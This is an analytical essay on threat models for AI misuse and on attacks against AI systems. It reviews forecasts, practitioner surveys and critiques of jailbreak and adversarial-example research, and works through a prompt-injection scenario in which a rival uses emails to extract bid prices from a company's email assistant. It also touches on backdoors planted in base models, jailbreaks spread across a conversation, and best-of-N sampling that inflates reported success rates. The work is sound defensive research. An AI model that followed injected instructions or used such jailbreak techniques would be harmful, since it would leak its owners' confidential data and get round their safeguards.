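Suppose they instead extend a known attack. In one kind of invoice fraud, a criminal gets into a supplier's mailbox, reads enough to learn who pays whom, and then writes in the supplier's style to announce a new bank account. This reading is slow, so the fraud is profitable only when invoices are large. If a language model does the reading, he can also target hundreds of small subcontractors. The company may lose money this way even though the criminal never touches its assistant, because he uses his own AI to deceive a clerk in accounts. Staff would not find this attack by applying STRIDE to the assistant, or find the disputed subcontract by studying invoice fraud.

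### The Oxford workshop

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presents the results of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and a further year of research. The participants were specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. After talks that focused on neglected risks, they split into groups to invent scenarios and then defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day and voted on which defences deserved study, but no one voted on the threats.

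They reasoned from general properties of AI. If a system does a task more cheaply than a person and is easy to copy, then more people can carry out a given attack, more often, and against victims who were not worth the effort before. Their main example was spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to one victim. These work better than mass mailings but take skilled labour to write, so automation should remove much of the trade-off between quality and quantity. AI systems also have weaknesses that people do not, so attackers gain new targets as the systems spread.

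They used this to list 19 kinds of misuse in digital, physical and political life, and illustrated some with short stories. In one, a cleaning robot of the same make as those a ministry uses slips into the building, recognises the finance minister and explodes. They considered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and warned that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts".

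Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey they cite, 62 per cent of attendees at the Black Hat security conference expected one within a year. They noted that an investigator may be unable to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation, so the first such attack could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The ranking at University College London

Two years later University College London (UCL) held a workshop on AI and future crime, looking up to 15 years ahead. The 31 delegates came from universities, companies, police and government, nearly all of them British. The organisers had collected examples from research, news and fiction, and delegates could add their own.

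Six teams rated the crimes on four dimensions: harm to victims, profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. For each dimension a team arranged the crimes on a grid of 16 squares, in columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the teams' scores, put the four dimensions on a common scale, and combined them:

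severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

The first sum represents the chance that the crime succeeds, and the second represents its consequences. The organisers ranked each crime by the smaller of the two, so a crime ranked high only if both sums were high.

Six of the 18 categories ranked as most worrying. Fake audio and video of real people came first. The others were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. Burglar robots small enough to enter through a cat flap were in the lowest group.

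The formula can give the same first sum to a crime that is hard to commit but impossible to stop as to one that is easy to commit and easy to stop, although the police would plan for them quite differently. Driverless vehicles finished in the top group even though the delegates thought that existing barriers and traffic restrictions would also work against them. The organisers called the weighting only broadly indicative.

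### Known attacks with one cheaper step

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including the use of Google's Gemini by known hacking groups from over 20 countries. They combined these with records of major incidents and chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws.

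The next step was to find out where attackers spend their effort. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the WannaCry ransomware. For each stage, they gave a range of working days and expenses, assuming that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. A second expert reviewed every estimate. The team converted days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

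The reason for looking at shares is simple. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of the cost, and AI removes a fraction *r* of that stage's cost, the whole attack becomes cheaper by

*s* × *r*

Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code or message) accounted for 36 per cent of an attack's cost on average, so halving that cost would make an attack 18 per cent cheaper. Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) averaged 19 per cent. Installing the malware accounted for about 3 per cent, so an AI that did it for free would reduce the total cost by only about 3 per cent.

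The team then picked 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested the bottleneck skills and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. It did best at evading detection and covering its tracks (40 per cent) and worst at exploiting software flaws (about 6 per cent). The team concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that current AI mainly added speed and scale. The result applies to one model in early 2025, but researchers can repeat the method with newer ones.

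The cost estimates are less reliable than they look. They assume the attacker is a well-paid Google employee repeating some of the most damaging attacks in history, not a small criminal gang. A single case can also swing the averages. The last stage of an attack, where the intruder steals or destroys something, cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it. All seven types of attack are older than today's AI systems, and they don't include prompt injection. A company that relied on this framework alone would prepare for better phishing but overlook prompt injection by the rival bidder.

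### Numbers from experts

Newer work tries to turn expert opinion into risk estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a modified Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss one another's reasoning and revise. The experts estimate how each factor in a risk model would change if AI could solve harder tasks on a benchmark. For each factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their reasons. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

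Expert panels take a lot of work. One model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies has ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert has to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. Two rounds take weeks or months. The companion paper also includes a simulated panel of language models, which is much quicker, but models trained on largely the same text are a poor substitute for people with different experience.

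These studies at least produce numbers that someone could compare with later events. Until someone does, a narrow range shows that the experts were confident but is very weak evidence that they were right.

### Grading the predictions

A prediction below is graded *borne out* if an organisation that investigates attacks has described real attackers doing what was predicted, or has treated the practice as already established. It is *partly borne out* if such an organisation has described real attackers doing only part of what was predicted. It is *not seen* if no such account had appeared by December 2026, though the attack may have happened unnoticed. Proofs of concept do not count. A prediction gets no grade if its wording doesn't make clear what would have proved it wrong.

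The five-year limit in the 2018 work applied to the technology, not the attacks, so later attacks count. If the deadline for attacks were February 2023, the predictions whose evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 would score lower.

Google's predictions come from its Cybersecurity Forecast 2026, which *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) summarises. Most of the evidence comes from Google's November 2026 threat report, as described in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* and Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) adds a case from the FBI.

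| Prediction | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: AI speeds up the discovery of new software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them | Partly borne out | Khaama Press reports that attackers have automated both steps, but mostly for flaws that were already known |
| 2018: AI uses victims' online information to write personalised phishing messages | Partly borne out | Rodriguez and colleagues list requests for persuasive fraud emails and for research on targets, but as separate tasks |
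| 2018: Ransomware armed with flaws found by AI infects hundreds of millions of devices | Not seen | Nobody could overlook an epidemic of that size |
| UCL: Callers with cloned voices talk their way into secure systems | Borne out | Greenberg wrote that attackers would "accelerate" such impersonation, so Google took it to be in use already |
| UCL: AI probes many systems in parallel, then attacks them all at once | Partly borne out | Hindustan Times describes AI agents that scan targets and adapt, but no simultaneous attack of this kind |
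| Google: Attackers use AI to make their operations faster and larger | Borne out | Google reported both, and in the FBI's case an attacker got from targeting to privileged access in under three hours |

I chose these six partly because evidence about them exists, so the tally is not a success rate.

Reports about computer intrusions also can't be used to check forecasts about exploding robots or driverless cars. Google made the forecast in the last row and is also the main source of evidence about it, so the FBI's case is more valuable than its size suggests.

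The broader 2018 expectation that AI would put existing attacks within reach of more people also has some support. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks.

Two of Google's most prominent predictions are too vague to grade. One was that attackers' use of AI would go from being the exception to being "the norm". Checking this would require knowing what share of attacks involve AI and what share counts as the norm. The other was a "significant rise" in targeted attacks on companies' AI systems. Google has since described North Korean hackers who altered the settings of an AI coding assistant so that it downloaded malicious software, but one campaign isn't enough to show a rise. A gradable prediction would have given a count for 2025 and a threshold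 for 2026.

Security companies that assess their own predictions also benefit from loose wording. In *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, Manky (2026) writes that events have supported a prediction by his employer, Fortinet, that automation and specialisation would help criminals work more efficiently. The prediction is so broad that it is hard to think of what events in any year would have refuted it.

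Some newer forecasts are easier to check because they give dates. IT-Online reports that the security firm TrendAI predicts criminal markets will price compromised systems according to their AI access by the end of 2027. Google has dated the stages of its own scale, according to ETV Bharat's *AI ব্যবহার করে বাড়বে হ্যাকিং ?* (2026). In November 2026 it expected attackers to run fairly simple attacks through teams of AI agents, with little human help, within one to three months. It expected complex, fully autonomous attacks three to six months after that, so by August 2027 at the latest. Google will still have to define what counts as a simple attack and as little human help.

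### Shared sources, vivid stories and rankings

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have all read the same things. Eight of the 36 participants listed for the Oxford workshop belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, which co-hosted it. The UCL organisers cited the Oxford report as a useful overview, and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both that report and the DeepMind framework.

Larger panels do little to cure this. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* experts is only as accurate as the average of

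*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With an invented but modest correlation of 0.3, UCL's 31 delegates are worth 3.1 independent experts. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would be worth 3.3.

Scenario writers face a different problem, because the details that make a story convincing also make it less likely. In another of the Oxford stories, criminals steal the password of a woman who manages a security robot. For the theft to succeed, an AI has to discover that she likes model trains, she has to notice an advertisement, ask for the brochure and open it, the malware inside has to work, and she has to log in afterwards. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance, the whole story would have a 26 per cent chance. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging such a detailed story more probable than a plainer one it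 contains.

Recent news can have a similar effect. During the UCL workshop, a story broke about a text generator whose makers thought it might be too dangerous to release. The organisers cited it to support the high achievability score for AI-written fake news, and acknowledged that current events had shaped the discussions and rankings.

Finally, a ranking contains no probabilities. The construction company needs to know how likely each attacker is to come and how much he would cost, but the UCL grids record only how the delegates ranked the crimes relative to each other. Each team had to put something in the worst column, however mild the threats on its list, and the delegates could have produced the same ranking if every crime had been half as likely.

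## Reviews of published attacks and surveys of practitioners

Unlike forecasters, who have to name the attackers they expect, researchers who demonstrate attacks often leave theirs unstated. Since 2018, several critics have compared the attackers implied in published papers with practice. Some counted what the papers cover, some asked practitioners what an outsider can reach, and some re-examined well-known cases to see whether anyone was harmed. They broadly agree that papers assume attackers have too much access and use more difficult methods than a criminal would choose. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this criticism than for others.

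### What 168 papers cover

In a review reported by Sinha and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) recorded which stages of an engagement were mentioned in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none described pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals, scope and rules with the system's owner), scanning for ways in, analysing the weaknesses found, or exploiting ordinary software. The cybersecurity papers covered more of the stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

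Sampling chance is unlikely to explain a missing stage. If 3 per cent of all AI red-team papers covered a given stage, a random sample of 99 papers would have a 0.97^99, or about 5 per cent, chance of including none of them. A stage could be missing for other reasons. A university group that queries a public model over the internet has no host to negotiate with and no network to scan. A company's red team may do all of this but publish only the interesting jailbreak. A search for papers on AI red-teaming will also mostly find papers that attack AI models, so the two most striking figures, 99 out of 99 and 0 out of 69, may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers.

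SEI's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) finds two main faults in the research: red teams attack the generative model instead of the system around it, and they don't connect their findings to real-world harm. The stage counts directly support the first criticism. The second needs other evidence, because a team can go through every stage and still find nothing that would hurt anyone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), an argument without new data, also criticizes the narrow focus on models. It adds that companies test what they have already built, when a red team could have asked at the start whether the problem needed AI at all.

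Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), a team mainly from Microsoft Research, had full access to working systems with millions of users, which most critics lack. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they report that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it had to work on data outside their valid range, and making each model more accurate did not solve the problem. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system, which suggests cutting off anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row as a simple defence. The paper doesn't name the products or count the weaknesses, so readers can't tell what share lay in the program logic.

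### Rules that no attacker has to follow

The researchers who took up adversarial examples after Szegedy and colleagues settled on a standard attacker. He may change every pixel of an image *x*, provided that the total change *r* stays within a limit *ε*, and he wins if the classifier *f* no longer gives the correct label *y*:

f(x + r) ≠ y, with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

The limit makes it easy to compare defences. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers it describes. According to Evtimov and colleagues' summary, they concluded that no realistic scenario requires a change too small to see, and that in many scenarios the attacker has a simpler way to succeed.

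Evtimov and colleagues came to the same view after examining their own systems. The rule misdescribes what attackers can do. Most cannot adjust individual pixels, because the model gets its images from a camera, and those who can have no reason to stay within *ε* when they could replace the whole picture. They cite a demonstration in which researchers made a self-driving vehicle stop or leave its lane by projecting false stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto the road, an attack that a defence proven only within *ε* is not guaranteed to stop.

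### What 271 practitioners allow

Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) made the complaint in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how a model's output would change with each small change to its input, and following it is a standard way to find *r*. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) cite that paper as showing that attacks in practice don't currently need the complexity of academic ones, and that a threat model should include costs, since attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend. They then set out to measure the gap between research and practice.

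Between April and July 2023, a study collected answers to an anonymous 43-question survey from 271 people who worked with AI in industry. It recruited them mainly through social media and Slack groups, did not pay them, and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. For the assumptions made in research, it relied on earlier surveys of the literature on six kinds of attack.

Of the respondents, 32.8 per cent let outsiders send inputs to their model and see the outputs, but not access the model itself or its training data. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1 per cent reported the access that a white-box attacker needs to fool a model with altered inputs, compared with 34.6 per cent for a black-box attacker. Outsiders had access to training data in 6.6 per cent of cases.

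The gap is clearest in the number of queries. Evasion here means fooling a model with altered inputs, and model stealing means copying one in the way Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
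| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on the middle of this range, while practitioners allow either very few queries or as many as anyone likes. Read row by row, the table supports them. But an attack that needs *q* queries works on every system that allows *q* or more, so the rows have to be added up from the bottom:

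reach(q) = share of systems that allow at least *q* queries

An attack that needs 100 queries could be used on 28.9 per cent of the respondents' systems, one that needs 1,000 on 24.1 per cent, and one that needs 100,000 on 16.7 per cent. Cutting the number of queries from 100,000 to 100 therefore adds only about 12 percentage points, and cutting it to a handful would add at most another 15.5. The larger of Tramèr and colleagues' two model thefts from Amazon took 1,485 queries, so between 16.7 and 24.1 per cent of these systems would have allowed enough queries for it, if they ran a suitable model. Grosse and colleagues make a similar calculation for attacks that need about 100 queries, but it weakens their main claim more than they admit. Research assumes too many queries, but mostly for systems that allow fewer than 100.

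An earlier survey covered 16 papers on poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to spoil the model. The attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the data in 13 of the papers and more in the other three. Yet 30.3 per cent of the practitioners surveyed took no training data from public sources, and another 20.4 per cent took less than a tenth from them. Even these figures overstate how much data an attacker could alter, since an attacker would rarely control everything a company collects from the web.

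The papers understate one opportunity for attackers. Almost half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned a model made by someone else, which means they trained it further on their own data. An attacker who plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) in the original model doesn't need access to the company's data. Only 12 of 32 papers on backdoors studied this situation.

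Neither the respondents' knowledge of security nor their knowledge of AI security correlated significantly with how much access they gave outsiders. Grosse and colleagues suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more. If so, a company's decision to sell its product differently could make a threat model based on today's access outdated.

The survey's estimates have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America. Seventy respondents answered only some of the questions, and respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about. The figures also describe companies' own models in 2023. They are weak evidence about products like the construction company's email assistant, where an outsider never queries the model directly but can get text to it by sending an email.

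### Eight "real-world" attacks, read again

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked for attacks that had happened outside universities, against the victim's wishes and with malicious intent. They started from the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and dropped attacks that lacked further documentation or were carried out entirely by hand. They added prominent papers presented as practical. This gave them eight cases, which they checked against six possible objections.

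| Case | What happened | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Researchers added text from the product's list of trusted files to malware, and the product let it through | The researchers reported it to the vendor, and criminal use was unconfirmed |
| Machine translation | Researchers trained a copy of a commercial service on its own answers | Academic setting, no obvious attacker, and the copy would not give a thief what he wanted |
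| Facial recognition service | A badly configured server exposed training data and code | An outsider reported it, and criminal use was unconfirmed |
| Patterned hat | A printed sticker hid the wearer's identity from face recognition | Academic setting, an easier way exists, and the sticker attracts attention |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to write emails that got past the original | Criminal use was unconfirmed, and other parts of the product still worked |
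| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Ordinary security measures could have largely prevented it |
| Bing and Google | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | None |
| Voice verification | A sound played during speech made the system accept the wrong person | Academic setting, ordinary defences exist, and the attacker's goal would not be met |

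The tax fraud is the only case in which someone clearly stole money. Microsoft denied copying Google in the way alleged, and neither company needed machine learning for what happened. Raff and colleagues judged that a real attacker would not achieve their goal in four of the eight cases.

Eight cases are very few, and the same three people chose and judged them. Their objections also confuse whether an attack happened with whether it could have been prevented. Asking for fingerprints is good advice for the tax office, but it casts no doubt on the fraud. It is also unsurprising that many ATLAS cases were demonstrations, because MITRE includes demonstrations on purpose. The exercise does show that authors had come to use "real-world" loosely, for anything from a theft to a test in a quiet room.

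Raff and colleagues also work out when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that altered inputs do not easily fool. Robust models usually make more ordinary mistakes. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the normal model succeeds, the two error rates are

- normal model = (1 − p)(1 − A) + p
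- robust model = 1 − A + z

and they are equal when z = pA. If the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the company can afford to lose only 0.95 of a percentage point. A robust model with less than 94.05 per cent accuracy would do more harm than good, even before the company pays the extra cost of training it.

This assumes that all errors cost the same. If an error caused by an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

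z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With *k* = 100, the company could give up almost 48 percentage points. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return it. Their advice that most companies can do without robust models therefore depends heavily on attacks being rare. They rate *p* at about zero for every white-box attack and every kind of poisoning, but these ratings are their own judgement.

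### Five ways a threat model drifts

A threat model drifts when its assumptions stop matching any real or likely attacker, usually because a different attacker is easier to study. Critics have described five ways this happens.

Researchers may test a model without testing the system around it. In the Proofpoint case, researchers found inputs that fooled a filter, but an email has to get past the whole product, and Raff and colleagues point out that several other parts of it were untouched. Evtimov and colleagues found that a system can also be vulnerable when each of its models works properly, because the weakness lies in the code that connects them.

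A paper may overlook an easier way to achieve the attacker's goal. In one published scenario, an attacker alters a medical scan so that an AI system detects cancer that isn't there or misses cancer that is. The attacker must reach the scan undetected, and Raff and colleagues observe that someone able to do that could more easily change the patient's written record. They make the same point about malware, because malware writers can buy or download tools that hide a program from antivirus software without using machine learning.

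Some threat models grant unrealistic access or unlimited attempts. The attack on voice verification appears to need a room of known size and contents, with the microphone at a set distance from the speaker. An impostor who phones a bank can control at most the room he calls from. Ten model-stealing papers describe attacks that need over 100,000 queries, which are realistic only where nobody counts the queries.

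Researchers may publish an attack without stating who would carry it out. Raff and colleagues could not tell who would want to copy the translation service. They argue that a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 5,000 times to cover every pair of its 100 or so languages, and might as well build his own service instead. That is true of a rival who wants to offer the whole service, but a small firm that translates only German manuals into English would need to run the attack once. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the threat is serious without knowing which attacker is meant.

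Finally, researchers may pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking what harm the attacks would cause. Evtimov and colleagues describe a competition, published in 2018, that rewarded attackers for lowering the accuracy of image classifiers and defenders for preserving it. A contest like this needs a simple score, but mislabeling a dog then counts as much as mislabeling a stop sign, so the winning method may be one that would do little harm.

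When a paper doesn't say who the attacker is or what they want, its other faults tend to be harder to see. Readers can't judge whether the attacker would realistically have the assumed access, or whether an easier route to the same goal exists.

### The quarrel over jailbreak papers

These complaints are sharpest about jailbreaks, which many researchers search for automatically. Javier Rando titled a post on the subject "Do not write that jailbreak paper". Sinha and colleagues report that critics fault jailbreak researchers for leaving their threat models implicit and for valuing marginal gains in success rate over effects on people outside the laboratory.

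*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 ICML workshop talk, takes a more moderate position. It argues that studying the worst-case attacker with advanced optimisation methods is worthwhile but takes up too much of the literature. Ordinary people can write a jailbreak themselves, whereas they can't easily make an adversarially altered photograph. Many write jailbreaks over a long conversation, and researchers have mostly ignored these people.

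The talk also questions what the success rates measure. Many benchmarks consist of requests that a model is supposed to refuse. Developers have since become less strict, and their current policies allow models to answer some of these requests. Suppose that a benchmark has 200 requests and that the developer now permits answers to 60 of them. A model that follows the policy perfectly will appear to fail 30 per cent of the time before anyone attacks it. If a jailbreak then makes it answer 14 of the 140 requests that are still forbidden, the researchers will report a success rate of 37 per cent, though the attack broke the policy in only 10 per cent of the cases where it could. (The figures are invented.)

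*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to distrust the scores. A tester who tries only one jailbreak, that works, will report a 100 per cent failure rate. If he also tries 99 that don't work, the rate falls to 1 per cent, though the model is just as vulnerable. The rate also gives a minor breach of policy the same weight as instructions for a biological weapon.

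Wang and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI want red teams to test each product against its own safety specification, a written statement of what the product must not do. A tool that helps novelists may need to describe a murder, while a mathematics tutor for children does not. Because the same output can be useful in one product and a failure in another, a single list of forbidden topics cannot settle what counts as harm for every model. They also want researchers to ask what the attackers want, how many there are, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep trying.

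Their answers lead to different experiments from the usual ones. Tests should limit the number of queries for an attacker who reaches a model over the internet, because the company can ban him or fix the weakness while he works. Red teams should put attacks spread over a conversation ahead of single messages, partly because models trained to resist single messages remain highly vulnerable to longer exchanges. When a harm takes many exchanges, the company also has time to notice the pattern and remove the user, even if the model answered some of his requests, so red teams should test the monitoring too.

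Wang and colleagues partly recognise a weakness in the proposal. The owner of a product writes its specification, and they mention that a company may benefit from an AI that is addictive to use. A product could therefore meet its specification while harming its users. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers also look for harms the specification leaves out, and they acknowledge the opposing view that research on risks to society needs a common standard of harm, whatever each developer prefers. A specification also doesn't describe an attacker, so a developer still needs a threat model. The construction company could forbid its assistant to reveal bid prices and still not know whether to expect an attack from a rival bidder or a dismissed employee.

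Not all single-message jailbreaks are trivial. Wang and colleagues note that one general technique can make many products vulnerable at once. Every company that uses the affected models needs to know about such a technique when a paper finds it, but learns very little from the tenth paper to raise its success rate by two points.

### How well the criticisms hold up

Defenders of generous assumptions say that security should not depend on an attacker's ignorance. Cryptographers have worked on this principle for over a century, and experience in machine learning supports it. Evtimov and colleagues list several studies in which attackers who knew how a defence worked broke it, despite its high benchmark scores. Grosse and colleagues add that a security assessment should not depend on a query limit, because the limit is a setting that someone can change. These arguments answer the complaint about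 access for worst-case tests, but not for papers that present the same attack as a likely threat. Experiments that give attackers different levels of access can show how much the assumption matters in each case.

Access that was unrealistic for an attacker can also become realistic. A developer may release a model's weights, a misconfigured server may expose them, or a company may put its model on customers' own computers, as Cylance did. Raff and colleagues argue that most readers don't need robust machine learning, but they consider it one of the few workable answers when the model runs on customers' computers.

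Releasing a model's weights often answers one objection to a jailbreak paper but raises another, which is that attackers don't need the jailbreak. According to Wang and colleagues, anyone who has the weights can usually remove the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. This is easier than using the elaborate white-box jailbreaks that researchers devise for open models. Those jailbreaks are useful to an attacker mainly if they also work on closed models that he can't fine-tune, and researchers who claim this have to test it. The jailbreaks can also help a developer by exposing weaknesses in a model it plans to offer only over the internet.

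Critics point to the small number of recorded attacks, and the usual reply is that victims may not notice them. If *N* attacks occur, victims notice a share *d* of them, and a share *s* of those reach the public record, then

expected number on record = N × d × s

If there are 1,000 attacks a year, one in 50 is noticed and one in 20 of those is published, the expected number of published attacks is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none will be published that year. Nobody knows the real value of *d*. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers were scattered around the middle of the scale, which made them useless.

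So an empty record is poor evidence that attacks are rare, and Raff and colleagues' ratings of about zero are too confident. An empty record is also no evidence that attacks are common. Anyone could use the same reply to defend any imagined threat, so a researcher who uses it still has to give some other reason to expect the attack. Attack logs from 2025 and 2026 can supply some of the missing evidence.

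The objection that attackers have easier options than attacking the model is strong but temporary. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on models will eventually become the easiest ones left. They also defend research on adversarial attacks as science, because it is worth knowing why a trivial change can overturn a model's decision, whether or not a criminal ever makes that change. This seems right. A paper that claims only to explain how models behave doesn't need an attacker, and it becomes a problem when the introduction adds one to make the work sound urgent.

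The criticism about testing models in isolation is the best supported. The Carnegie Mellon counts and Evtimov and colleagues' inspection of working systems both support it. So does a survey, cited by Wang and colleagues, of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which ignored how people would use the model. Testing a component is still reasonable if researchers don't present the result as a verdict on the whole product. Similarly, success rates are a fair way to compare two defences against the same attacks, but they are a poor estimate of harm.

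None of the replies is a good reason to leave the attacker undefined in a paper. Even a worst-case attacker has a goal and some limits, and describing them takes a paragraph.

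## Experiments that change the assumed attacker

The dispute over generous assumptions turns on how much an attacker gains from them, and researchers can measure that. They attack one target twice, with the same goal and the same definition of success, and change one thing about the attacker: what he knows, what he can reach, or how often he may try. Then

effect of the assumption = success rate with it − success rate without it

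The construction company could do this with a copy of its email assistant and a made-up bid price. One team knows only which vendor's assistant it faces, as the rival does, while another also has the assistant's instructions and filter settings. Each team may send twenty emails. If the informed team gets the price in 35 per cent of trials and the other in 30, the company needn't spend much effort finding out whether the rival could obtain the instructions. A gap of 60 points would make that question urgent. The teams must be about equally skilled, because a difference in skill could also produce a gap. A single team can play both parts only if it starts with the less informed one, since testers can't forget instructions they have read.

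### One attempt or a hundred

The number of attempts is the easiest assumption to vary, and in the simplest case a formula predicts its effect. Suppose that each malicious email works with probability *p*, whatever happened to the others. One email fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* emails all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

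If *p* is 2 per cent for the email assistant, the chances are as follows.

| Emails the attacker can send | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3, before the system locks him out | 6% |
| 20, the rival's limit | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

A tester could accurately report any of these figures as the success rate of the same attack on the same assistant. The table also shows that blocking the sender after three failures cuts the risk from an attacker who would have sent a hundred emails from 87 per cent to 6, without any improvement to the model. This assumes he can't carry on from a new address.

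The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. An attacker may learn from a failed email, which makes the next one more likely to work. The company may notice the failed email, which makes the next one less likely to work. A version that allows for both is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

where *p_i* is the chance that attempt *i* works after all the earlier ones have failed. This is always correct, but it needs *k* probabilities instead of one.

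Independence also fails when the 2 per cent is an average over different targets. Suppose half of all such assistants obey a malicious email 4 per cent of the time, and the other half have a filter that always stops it. The average is still 2 per cent, but if an attacker sends a hundred emails to an assistant chosen at random, there is only a 49 per cent chance that at least one works. If one assistant in fifty always obeys and the rest never do, the chance stays at 2 per cent however many emails the attacker sends. Measuring what a persistent attacker could do therefore requires attacking each target repeatedly.

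### Success rates that cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a published example to show that the number of attempts allowed can determine which of two jailbreaks appears more successful. An earlier paper reported that its method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. But the new method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising for judgement, while the established method drew only one. Over 392 attempts, even a request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

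They then tested how much of the advantage came from repetition. Because the new method varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, they ran 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, with 49 responses for each. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20 per cent under nearly every setting, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded, and that chance grows quickly over 49 attempts.

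The same mistake can exaggerate how much complicated jailbreaks improve on plain, unmodified requests. One large comparison tried each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 times per request but tried the plain requests only once, and 31 per cent of those worked on the smallest Llama 2 model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to that model 50 times each, with high randomness, 83 per cent worked at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88 per cent, and most had scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave, but anyone can make the same mistake when testing a new model.

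Two success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Accuracy depends largely on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. Suppose the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and mistakes a share *f* of the failures for successes. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected reported rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

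In one of the paper's examples, an attack works half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. Yet the reported rates are 60 and 46 per cent. This happens if *t* and *f* are 0.9 and 0.3 for one system but 0.76 and 0.16 for the other. Ranking the systems by these rates would show a 14-point difference in safety that doesn't exist. The paper therefore recommends reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak.

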